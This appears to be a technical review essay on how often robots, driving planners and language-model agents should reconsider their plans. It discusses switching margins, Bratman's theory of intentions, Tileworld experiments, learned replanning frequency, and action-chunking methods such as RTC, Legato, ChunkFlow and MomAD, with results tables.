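If one reading in a thousand falsely shows an obstacle and the car takes 20 readings a second, it will brake needlessly about 72 times an hour, which could cause rear-end collisions. A one-second delay is a crude way to prevent this, since waiting for a second positive reading adds only 0.05 seconds. If errors were independent, requiring the second reading would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 hours. Successive errors usually aren't independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

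Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the agent can still act on it when it arrives. The robot in the shared corridor can switch lifts just as well at the junction, but a car 1.2 seconds from a collision becomes less able to avoid it with every tenth of a second. A collision is also far worse than a needless stop. If it is a thousand times as bad, and braking would prevent it, the car should brake as soon as the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%.

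A switching margin doesn't necessarily stop a robot from reacting to sudden danger. In the controllers of Tuna and colleagues, the cost of a state rises to infinity at the edge of an obstacle, so no finite margin μ can keep the vehicle on a course that the controller predicts will end in a crash. But dwell times and commitment windows keep the robot on its plan however high the cost rises, and smoothing can hide a sudden danger for several planning rounds.

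Safety checks should therefore use the latest measurements and bypass the margin and every other rule that keeps a plan in place. Howard lets three events end a commitment early: a predicted risk above a set limit, a gain much larger than the usual margin, and a new observation that invalidates the plan. When the predicted risk exceeds the limit, the robot may not have time to compare new routes, so it needs a safe action it can take immediately, such as braking.

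Hysteresis is still useful once the robot has stopped. If it set off again at the first clear reading, a flickering sensor could make it stop and start repeatedly in front of a person. It should brake at the first credible sign of danger but wait for several clear readings before it moves again.

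## How often an agent should reconsider its plan

A switching margin determines whether a robot changes its plan after comparing it with the alternatives. Designers also have to choose how often the robot makes this comparison.

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people form intentions partly because they have too little time to deliberate about everything at the moment of acting. Suppose the hospital robot intends to be at the laboratory hatch at ten o'clock. It no longer has to weigh this errand against every other use of its morning, and it can dismiss any option that would make it late. The intention also helps the robot coordinate with its own later activities and with other people, since it can plan its next errand to start from the basement and the technician can arrange to be at the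 hatch.

Both benefits depend on the robot not reconsidering its intention too readily. If it reconsidered every minute, it would deliberate as much as if it had never formed the intention, and the technician couldn't count on it to turn up. But a robot that never reconsidered would keep heading for the hatch even after the ward had cancelled the test.

Bratman proposed judging an agent's general habits of reconsideration instead of each decision separately. A committed agent sometimes keeps its plan when it would have chosen differently had it reconsidered, which can look irrational. The habit can still be good if it saves more than the agent loses by occasionally missing a better option.

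Computer scientists built these ideas into "belief-desire-intention" agents, which store their commitments separately from their information and their goals. Rao and Georgeff (1995) cite Bratman for the view that this design matters when an agent has limited resources for deliberation.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks. Researchers can speed up or slow down these changes to compare ways of deciding when to reconsider a plan. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

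In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and later vanish, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before deliberating again, while a cautious agent reconsiders before every move. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on deliberation that rarely changed their plans. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they soon noticed that a hole had vanished or a nearer one had appeared.

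Frequent replanning can slow an agent down considerably when planning takes time. If a hole is ten moves away and each round of planning takes as long as two moves, a bold agent that plans once reaches the hole in 12 time steps. A cautious agent that plans before each move needs 30, and the hole may have vanished by then.

### Deliberating when it is likely to pay

Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't be sure of this without deliberating, so it has to estimate. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) treats deliberation as one more possible action, an idea taken from Russell and Wefald. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's next action minus what the agent loses by spending time thinking. If the value is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise it carries out the next step of its plan.

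In the grid world, they turn this into a simple rule. The agent deliberates if

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a cell / expected number of new holes.

The agent knows how often holes appear on average, but not when or where. Suppose the average cell is nine moves away and three holes have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent then reconsiders if the hole it is heading for is more than three moves away. Just after deliberating, it expects hardly any new holes, so it acts. It also tends to keep going when it has almost reached its hole.

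The rule is crude and makes the agent deliberate somewhat too readily, because if three holes appear at random places, the nearest will on average be about six moves away, not three. In simulations on a 20 × 20 grid, the adaptive agent still scored higher than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change when planning took no time. When a round of planning took four time steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Slow planning hurt the cautious agent's performance most.

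Slower planning made the adaptive agent less committed to its plan. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change in the world while the agent is planning, so replanning sooner becomes attractive.

Even when planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slow worlds, up to a rate of change of about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. Schut and Wooldridge find this intuitive, but they don't explain why the cautious agent scored lower. An agent that always heads for the nearest hole gets one move closer to a hole with every step, unless its hole vanishes, so it can't have dithered as the robot did between the lifts. Perhaps it too often left older holes to expire while it went after newer ones. Without an explanation, the result is only weak evidence that constant replanning does harm even when planning takes no time.

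### Language-model agents that plan too often

A common way to run a language model as an agent, called ReAct, prompts it to reason before every action. This makes it a cautious agent. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, ask when that reasoning is worthwhile. In their framework, the model can write a new plan before its next action or output the action alone and keep its old plan. It should write a new plan only if

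V(new plan) − V(old plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The left side is the expected gain in future reward. On the right, C_tokens is the cost of generating the text and C_latency the cost of the delay. C_noise is the harm done by erratic changes of plan, which they model as

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.8, planning at every step instead of every fourth step raises this cost from 0.05k to 0.2k. The formula is conceptual, and Paglieri and colleagues don't measure its terms directly.

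In this framework, a new plan automatically replaces the old one, even if it is worse. The gain on the left can therefore be negative, in which case replanning would do harm even if it used no resources.

The idea was tested in two environments. In the first, a graph search, the agent moves from node to node towards a target but sees only the connections near its current position, so it often runs into dead ends. The second, Crafter, is a Minecraft-style survival game where the agent has to find food, fend off monsters and make tools. Both environments pause while the agent thinks, so it isn't penalized for delay.

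The table gives the results for Crafter. The first three rows are for Llama 3.3 70B, which received no special training. The other rows are for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

| Model and training | When it plans | Average reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, none | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, none | Every fourth step | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, none | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
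| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | Its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the large model, planning at every step was hardly better than never planning, and it used more than three times as many tokens as planning at every fourth step. The large model's reward doesn't subtract anything for tokens, so a penalty for extra computation doesn't explain the lower score from planning at every step.

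One possible reason comes from the graph search, where Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, as if it kept changing its mind. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, but moderate planning made the model's behaviour more consistent.

Instability may not be the whole explanation, because frequent planning also fills the model's context with text that can distract it. Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's decline in Crafter happened because the model sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

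The best frequency also depended on the model and the task. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it planned often than when it planned about once, at the start, or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for Gemini to need plans. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse the more it planned, both in Crafter and in a set of text games. These models are old by now; the Llama models date from 2024 and Gemini from 2025.

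### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained the 8B model to choose when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well in the game.

As the last row of the table shows, the small model slightly outperformed the best version of the large one while using 85% fewer tokens. Without the examples, reinforcement learning produced an agent that did worse when it could plan than when it couldn't.

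During reinforcement learning, the agent began to plan less often and write shorter plans. Another language model judged that the fully trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after imitation alone. It also judged that the agent replaced 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35%. The remaining plans, about 39%, ended in neither way, so the agent was still far from Bratman's ideal of well-judged commitment.

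Explicit plans may also matter less after enough training. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for each plan token, it planned less, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had absorbed much of the planning into its weights, so it could act sensibly without writing a plan down. However, people can't inspect or correct a plan that the agent never writes.

### Learning how many actions to carry out

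When an agent makes a plan, it can also decide when to replan by choosing its execution depth, which is the number of planned actions it carries out before looking again. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. It adds two small components to a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. One proposes the next eight actions, and the other chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight.

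Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, shows why the right depth varies. In one example, a model with a fixed depth of four miscounts and chooses left, left, left, up. The third move pushes a box into a corner, permanently trapping it. PACE looks again after the risky push, then carries out longer sequences when the moves are safe, and solves the puzzle.

Gathering evidence can also be pointless if the agent looks at the results too late. In a simulated science task, a model had to test whether an apricot conducts electricity. It planned eight actions at once to wire up a circuit, look at the bulb and put the apricot in the box for conductors. None of the wires connected, but the model had already chosen its answer, and it failed the task.

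Each round of planning uses one decision from a fixed budget, no matter how many actions follow, and the agent fails if it runs out of decisions before finishing. Li and colleagues compared PACE with the same trained model at every fixed depth from one to eight, and picked the best fixed depth for each setting after seeing the results. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld consists of science tasks such as the apricot one.

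| Setting | Decisions allowed | Best fixed depth | Success at that depth | Success, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 15 | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | 6 | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| ALFWorld, seen | 9 | 4 or 7 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 9 | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 9 | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% |
| ScienceWorld, long | 18 | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% |

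PACE's success rate was 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points higher than the best fixed depth's, and it used fewer decisions on average in all seven settings. The smallest gain, on Sokoban, could easily be chance. The puzzle success rates are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test puzzles of each kind, so PACE probably solved only two more Sokoban puzzles than the best fixed depth did. The gains in the other settings were all larger.

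Much of PACE's benefit may come from a few well-chosen exceptions to its usual depth. On the medium ScienceWorld tasks, it chose a depth of eight in 83% of its decisions, yet it succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the same model with a fixed depth of eight. In both puzzles, it chose longer sequences near the solution and shorter ones further away. Li and colleagues don't establish which of these choices improved its performance.

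The comparison may also favour PACE a little, because the model learned its actions while its depth varied. A model trained from the start for one fixed depth might do better at that depth. On the sliding puzzle, the model before reinforcement learning reached 48.4% with its best fixed depth, above the 45.3% in the table.

These experiments limit how many decisions an agent can make, so they don't test whether it should replan constantly when there is no such limit. With six decisions, an agent that replans after every action can make only six moves, so it can't solve the example Sokoban puzzle, which needs ten, however good its plans are.

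### Replanning when something contradicts the plan

An agent can replan in response to an event instead of fixing a depth in advance. For an agent that uses websites, the simplest trigger is a failed step. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let agents replan once after such a failure on 104 live-website tasks. The agent could continue from its last successful step or discard the whole plan.

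One round of replanning substantially raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, the model studied most closely, but brought minimal gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the failures had little to do with the plan, and replanning can't do much for an agent that has a good plan but clicks the wrong button. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page.

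When agents work together, a plan can go out of date before anything fails. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) study this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, using a simulated kitchen where a language-model agent cooks with a partner it has never met. If the partner switches from washing dishes to plating food, the agent should probably stop plating and do something else.

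The agent assigns a probability to each task its partner might be doing and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it watches. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to washing and a 20% chance to plating. The partner then makes a move that someone washing would make with probability 0.1 and someone plating would make with probability 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.08 for washing and 0.12 for plating, and dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives updated probabilities of 40% and 60%.

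The agent checks whether its partner's move contradicts its current belief about the partner's task before it updates that belief. The move was surprising because the agent believed the partner was washing. If the agent updated first, it would no longer find the move surprising, because plating explains it well. The agent interrupts its own task only if its earlier belief was also stable and confident, and if it hasn't replanned very recently. These conditions work like the dwell times and margins that stop a robot from wavering.

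Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three others. The first causes replanning every ten steps, the second whenever the partner finishes a task or picks up a relevant item, and the third whenever a separate language model recommends it. The table gives the average reward, with the number of replans per episode in brackets, for two kitchen layouts and three groups of partners.

| Layout and partners | Contradicted belief | Every ten steps | Partner events | Language-model judge |
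|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,370 (115) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 202 (88) | 201 (111) |
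| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

In the first row, the agent earned about as much reward with two replans per episode as with 43 to 169. The differences are small compared with the variation in single runs, which was about 400 either way. In the second row, the agent did clearly better when it replanned every ten steps, so waiting for a contradiction can mean replanning too little. Every version of the agent failed on a third layout, which forces the two cooks to depend on each other.

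The trigger helped by giving the new agent a rule for interrupting its current task, not a better idea of what its partner was doing. ProAgent, an older agent without such a rule, identified the partner's task correctly 78% of the time in the open kitchen, against 79% for the new agent. But even when its belief was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent.

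### Whether better models make constant replanning harmless

Language models have become cheaper to run and better at planning, so perhaps agents can replan at every step. In Paglieri and colleagues' formula, cheaper tokens reduce C_tokens and faster models reduce C_latency. Better plans reduce C_noise, which disappears if Q reaches 1.

The kitchen experiments offer some support for this view. An agent that replanned 169 times per episode used far more computation than one that replanned twice, but earned about the same reward.

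The Crafter results suggest the opposite. The large Llama model faced effectively no penalty for planning, yet it still did worse when it planned at every step than at every fourth. A better model might close that gap because it would write fewer bad plans. But switching between good plans can also cause instability. The hospital robot lost minutes by wavering between two excellent lift routes, so Q would have been close to 1. The formula omits this loss because it treats only poor plans as a source of instability.

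Nor do better plans remove Bratman's other reason for commitment, coordination, which is also Tewari's reason to keep a plan when replanning is free.

Goel and colleagues also ran their selective agent with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. Across nine combinations of layout and partners, the newer model earned more in four, less in four and the same in one. They didn't report results for the more frequent replanning triggers with GPT-5.2, so the comparison can't show whether constant replanning becomes less wasteful or more useful with a stronger model.

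Li and colleagues asked several 2026 models to choose their own execution depth, which the models had not been trained to do. The table compares the models' success rates when they chose the depth with their success rates at the best of four fixed depths, again picked after the results were known.

| Model | Sokoban: own choice | Best fixed | ALFWorld: own choice | Best fixed | ScienceWorld: own choice | Best fixed |
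|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.3% | 10.9% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 54.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.3% | 18.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.8% | 43.8% | 91.4% | 95.7% | 68.0% | 72.9% |

GPT-5.6 Terra chose its depth well in Sokoban, but on the science tasks all three models would have done better with a suitable fixed depth. They ran at low reasoning effort, which may have hurt their results. Still, a model that can nearly always complete a household task may choose poorly when to look again. The limit on decisions applied here too, so these tests don't show how the models would do if they could replan after every action without running out.

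Better models also need to replan less often, because their plans stay valid for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its 98.7% in ALFWorld by carrying out eight actions at a time. With a stronger model, an extra replan therefore does less harm but also brings less benefit.

If planning takes negligible time and compute, an agent can compute a new plan at every step without adopting it. The agents in Crafter could not do this because each new plan automatically replaced the last. The hospital robot could re-estimate the queues every second and still be at the hatch at ten if it switched plans only when the gain exceeded a margin that included what other people would lose by the change.

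## Abrupt plan changes in learned robot and driving planners

A planner can apply a switching margin only if it can score its old and new plans on the same scale. Many learned robot policies output actions without a score, so they can switch to a very different plan without comparing it with the old one.

These policies usually learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar actions in similar situations. If half the operators steer the hospital robot to the left of the pillar and half to the right, the recordings contain two modes, and a good network learns both. Even one person's demonstrations vary. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a robot's two arms pass a strip of tape between them in mid-air. One person recorded all the demonstrations,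 but the handover happened in a different place each time.

### A fresh choice every time

Many learned policies generate their actions from random numbers. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts with a list of random numbers and adjusts it in several small steps into a plausible sequence of actions. On the centre line, some starting lists become a path to the left of the pillar and others a path to the right. If both sides are equally likely and the policy draws new random numbers at each replan, successive plans disagree half the time. If the policy goes left 70% of the time, they disagree 42% of the time.

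The robot choosing between two lifts wavered because its estimates were noisy. A policy that draws random numbers can waver even if it receives two identical camera images. The wavering should stop once the robot is well to one side of the pillar, because hardly any operator who had gone that far would then have switched to the other side. But a robot that replans every centimetre makes many random choices before it gets there.

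Driving planners often instead produce a fixed set of candidate trajectories, score each one and follow the one with the highest score. If the path to the left of a parked van scores 0.51 and the path to the right scores 0.49, a slightly different camera image can reverse the order and make the planned path jump to the other side. Song and colleagues argue that earlier planners of this type did not account for this problem because they chose a trajectory using only the current image.

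### Why averaging the modes fails

The simplest way to stop a network from jumping between modes is to train it to output a single path. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the demonstrations. If half the operators pass 0.5 m to the left of the pillar's centre and half pass 0.5 m to the right, the average path goes straight into the pillar. Minimising absolute error doesn't help, because every path between the left and right ones has the same total error, including the one through the pillar.

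*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose current plan goes above an obstacle while its new plan goes below. Jumping from one to the other requires very high acceleration. Averaging the two plans makes the change gentler but produces poor actions.

Averaging two plans is harmless when both belong to the same mode. If one plan passes 0.50 m to the left of a pillar and the other passes 0.54 m to the left, a path at 0.52 m is fine.

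### Action chunks and their boundaries

An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that a learned policy outputs at once. In the basic form, the policy observes the scene, outputs the next k actions, and executes them all before observing again. With k = 50, it makes only ten decisions in a 500-step task, so it has fewer chances to change modes. Zhao and colleagues explain that chunks also help with pauses in the demonstrations. A policy whose only input is the current image can't determine how long the robot has been still, but a chunk can contain the whole pause and the movement after it.

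However, the robot can't react to anything new until the chunk ends, and the next chunk may not continue smoothly from the last. A smaller execution depth lets the robot react sooner but creates more boundaries where it can change modes.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, measured the effect of execution depth by running the same policies with replanning after every eight actions and after every action. PushT is a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and One Leg is a simulated furniture-assembly task. The table gives success rates, including for two ways of using overlapping chunks.

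| Task and policy | Replan every 8 actions | Replan every action | Average the predictions | Select one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, deterministic network | 33.0% | 0.2% | 33.2% | 88.2% |
| PushT, diffusion policy | 72.6% | 64.9% | 74.1% | 96.0% |
| One Leg, deterministic network | 50.2% | 0.0% | 43.6% | 74.4% |
| One Leg, diffusion policy | 63.8% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 78.1% |

Replanning after every action ruined three of the four combinations. Random switching between modes cannot explain all of these failures, because the deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, failed too. It may still have jumped between modes as the input changed, or it may have stalled by repeating the first moment of a pause. The experiment therefore shows that these policies depend on chunks, but not how much of the damage comes from changing plans.

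### Temporal ensembling

Zhao and colleagues introduced temporal ensembling to smooth the jerks between chunks. The policy produces a new chunk at every step and keeps the old ones, so it has several predictions for the current action. The robot carries out their weighted average. The oldest prediction has weight 1, and the i-th prediction after it has weight exp(−mi), where m is a constant.

Suppose m is 0.1 and the robot has four predictions as it reaches the pillar. The three older ones pass 0.5 m to the left of the pillar's centre, and the newest passes 0.5 m to the right. The newest has about 21% of the total weight, so the average passes 0.29 m to the left. The older predictions keep the robot from changing sides, but following the average makes it hit the pillar.

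In tests on real robots, Zhao and colleagues' complete system inserted a battery into a remote control in 24 of 25 trials, while the four earlier methods never succeeded. They credit both chunks and ensembling, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effects from those of other differences between the systems. The table shows Weng and colleagues' more direct comparison of averaging with plain chunks. Averaging made little difference on PushT and reduced success on One Leg by 7 to 11 percentage points.

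Weng and colleagues' method keeps the eight latest predictions for the present moment and has a small network select one of them, so the robot never carries out a mixture of modes. The network tended to select recent predictions during precise work such as insertion, and more often stayed with the same chunk while moving a part across the table. The network also learned by trial and error, which took 1,000 rounds of 256 simulated episodes for PushT, so the large gains in the results table don't all come from selecting instead of averaging.

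They also tested a penalty for leaving the current chunk, which resembles a penalty on plan change inside an optimiser. On One Leg, a small penalty raised the deterministic policy's success rate from 68.1% to 74.4%, but a penalty five times as large lowered it to 67.5%. The robot moved more smoothly as the penalty increased. The original policy, without any selection, had the lowest average acceleration and the lowest success rate, 50.2%.

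### Real-time chunking

Large robot models add another difficulty because the robot has to do something while they compute. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Black and colleagues cite one that needs at least 321 milliseconds to produce each chunk of actions, even after other researchers optimised it for speed. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second would complete 16 in that time. If it stops to wait, its motion is jerky. If it keeps moving, the new chunk is based on images that are already out of date.

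Real-time chunking (RTC) computes the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one, and makes the two fit together. Its developers compare this to inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

Suppose that each chunk has 16 actions, that computing one takes as long as four actions, and that the robot has 11 actions left in its current chunk. RTC treats the new chunk as follows:

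- The robot will carry out the next four old actions before the new chunk is ready, so RTC freezes them.
- The following seven old actions guide the new chunk, with weights that fall from 0.71 to 0.01.
- The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the policy chooses them freely.

At each step of refining the random numbers, RTC estimates the final chunk and nudges this estimate towards the old actions in proportion to the weights. Black and colleagues found that freezing alone is often not enough, especially when the delay is short. A few frozen actions guide the new chunk only weakly, so it can still switch to another mode right after them.

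RTC was tested on 12 fast-moving simulated tasks and six real tasks for a two-armed robot. With RTC, the robot could light a match despite delays of over 300 milliseconds. It completed the same motion 20% faster than when it stopped to compute, and moved more smoothly than with temporal ensembling. The first ten seconds of one match-lighting run illustrate the smoothness.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that RTC's corrections take extra computing time, which lengthens the delay RTC is meant to hide. That paper and several others therefore move this work into training.

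### Mode switches under RTC, and Legato

In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a robot can still switch plans under RTC. In a bowl-stacking task, their two-armed robot alternated between bowls and between arms from one chunk to the next, and made visibly hesitant corrections.

They attribute these "spurious" switches to RTC because it corrects chunks from a network that never learned to continue an earlier one. But their comparisons don't include the same policy without smoothing, so the bowl-stacking run shows that mode switches can still happen with RTC but doesn't show that RTC causes them.

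An alternative, Legato, trains the network to continue an existing chunk of actions. During training, the first actions in each chunk start as the correct actions instead of random numbers. Later actions start as a mix of the two, with the correct action's share falling gradually to zero. When the robot is running, the unused part of its old chunk replaces the correct actions.

Legato mixes in the old actions before every refinement step. Liu and colleagues first tried mixing them in only once, at the start, but the new chunk drifted away from the old one during refinement. Repeated mixing also moves the actions, so the network could overshoot. Legato therefore trains the network to account for this movement. With five refinement steps and a mixing share of 0.1, for example, the network learns to move an action at only half the usual speed at first, and the mixing supplies the other half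 of the movement.

Liu and colleagues compared Legato with RTC on five real tasks. Both methods started from the same pretrained model (π0.5) and used the same training data. In the table, "mismatch" is the typical difference between the overlapping actions of successive chunks, multiplied by 1,000. The score measures how much of the task the robot completed.

| Task | Time, RTC | Time, Legato | Mismatch, RTC | Mismatch, Legato | Score, RTC | Score, Legato |
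|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 52.9 s | 42.7 s | 6.8 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Pour | 95.1 s | 75.7 s | 7.6 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Put items in a box | 35.5 s | 30.4 s | 10.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Open a drawer | 26.0 s | 21.8 s | 12.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Fold a towel | 25.9 s | 20.0 s | 11.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Legato cut completion times by 15% to 23%, more than the roughly 10% given in the paper's abstract. Scores rose slightly on every task, but each difference is less than twice its standard error, so the gain is not clear on any single task. With two other models, π0 and GR00T N1.6, pouring time fell by only 5% and 7%.

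Liu and colleagues attribute the shorter times to less switching between modes. This is plausible, especially for the bowls, where the robot has many equally good choices. But the table doesn't show how often the robot changed bowls or arms, and smoother motion within one mode would also save time. On the pouring task, RTC was hardly faster than temporal ensembling, which took 96.9 seconds in a separate comparison.

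A robot that follows its old chunk too closely may react late when something moves. Liu and colleagues warn that too much training of this kind can make a policy less responsive, and they recommend starting from a strong pretrained policy. The five tasks mainly test whether the robot can stick to a good choice rather than whether it can drop one that has become bad.

### ChunkFlow

*ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to blending but trains the network so that consecutive chunks already agree before the robot blends them. Each chunk has ten actions, eight of which overlap with the previous chunk. Over those eight actions, the robot shifts gradually from the old predictions to the new ones. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, and further penalties discourage sudden changes within a chunk. The network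 also receives the robot's last four actions, which can indicate the current mode.

Yang and colleagues argue that a larger overlap makes consecutive chunks agree better, because the scene changes less between them. Like AdaReP's regret bounds, their proof assumes that small changes in the input have at most proportional effects, so it covers jitter within one mode but not a switch from going left to going right.

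Tests of the method used LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several steps each. The boundary jump is the average difference between overlapping predictions.

| Policy | Success | Boundary jump | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% | 0.167 | 9.0 ms |
| π0.5 with RTC | 83.7% | 0.115 | 18.5 ms |
| ChunkFlow | 93.4% | 0.082 | 4.4 ms |

RTC made the motion smoother but lowered the success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothing has to be part of training, because blending mismatched chunks afterwards does not correct the underlying errors.

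The comparison may be unfair to RTC, which Black and colleagues designed for robots that keep moving while the model computes. They built new test tasks because little moves in the standard simulated ones unless the robot moves it. *SEAM* (2026) also contradicts the general conclusion. Its method needs no retraining and steers each new chunk towards the unused end of the previous one. On the same set of tasks, also called LIBERO-10, the method reduced the jumps between chunks while preserving task success.

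Yang and colleagues also tested ChunkFlow on two real tasks, pulling a strip of cloth from a stack and inserting a block into a tight fixture, and report nine successes in ten trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate reliability precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

### Smoother motion without more success

Further results in *ChunkFlow* suggest that jumps between chunks may do little harm in some benchmarks. In CALVIN, a simulated robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. Without smoothing, the policy completed 4.29 tasks on average, with a boundary jump of 0.493. Yang and colleagues then added blending, a moving average, and a "warm start" that carries over part of the previous chunk's internal state, all without retraining the policy. The jump fell to 0.209, and the robot completed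 4.30 tasks on average.

The paper reports exactly the same figures for ChunkFlow. Either simple smoothing works as well as special training on this benchmark, or the same run appears in the paper under two names. Either way, more than halving the jump had almost no effect on success.

Using the warm start alone comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing afresh, because it makes each chunk depend on the previous one. It reduced the actions' squared second differences, a measure of abrupt changes, by 40%, while the score rose only from 4.29 to 4.31. Another policy, FLOWER, had a boundary jump twice as large as ChunkFlow's but completed more tasks, 4.54 on average.

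Blending can even make a policy perform worse. When Yang and colleagues overlapped the action chunks of a policy that hadn't been trained for it, its score fell from 4.29 with no overlap to 3.60 with an overlap of eight actions. One likely reason is that the chunks conflicted. More frequent replanning may also have contributed, since a larger overlap requires it and it hurt several policies in Weng and colleagues' tests.

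Success rates miss some of the harm caused by abrupt plan changes. A robot that reaches for one bowl, stops and reaches for another still succeeds if it finishes within the time limit. On Liu and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, Legato cut the completion time by ten seconds, about a fifth, but barely changed the score. Success rates also don't measure wear on the motors or the effect on a person working next to the robot.

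Researchers could measure the harm from mode switches directly by running one policy at a fixed execution depth and forcing it to switch modes at chosen moments. Comparing those runs with undisturbed ones would show how much time each switch adds and how much it lowers the success rate, separately from the effects of retraining, delay and more frequent replanning.

### MomAD: giving a driving planner momentum

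MomAD, the driving planner by Song and colleagues, uses its previous trajectory to steady the next. At each update, the underlying planner proposes 18 candidates: six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. MomAD then takes these steps:

1. It converts the candidates to the car's coordinates at the previous update, so that it can compare them with the previous trajectory.
2. It selects the candidate closest to that trajectory, by Hausdorff distance.
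3. It combines the network's internal description of that candidate with its descriptions of the previous update's candidates, giving more weight to those that scored well.
4. It generates a new set of candidates from the result and follows the one with the highest score.

The previous trajectory therefore influences the new one but doesn't determine it. If a child runs into the road, MomAD's last step can still select a candidate that brakes. But MomAD has no explicit switching margin, so the plan could still switch when the final scores are nearly tied.

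Most recorded driving is straight ahead, which gives a planner little reason to change its plan. Song and colleagues therefore selected 17 turning scenes with 680 samples from nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, and compared MomAD with SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. For six-second plans, the average distance between old and new planned positions (TPC) was 2.90 m with SparseDrive and 1.93 m with MomAD, a 33% reduction.

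The paper's abstract also reports a 26% reduction in the collision rate on these scenes, but its results table shows the rate falling from 2.57% to 2.31%, a drop of 0.26 percentage points, or about 10%. If each sample contributes 12 planned positions, that is at most about 21 fewer collisions among some 8,000 positions. These are only predicted collisions, and the recorded traffic does not react to the planner's proposals.

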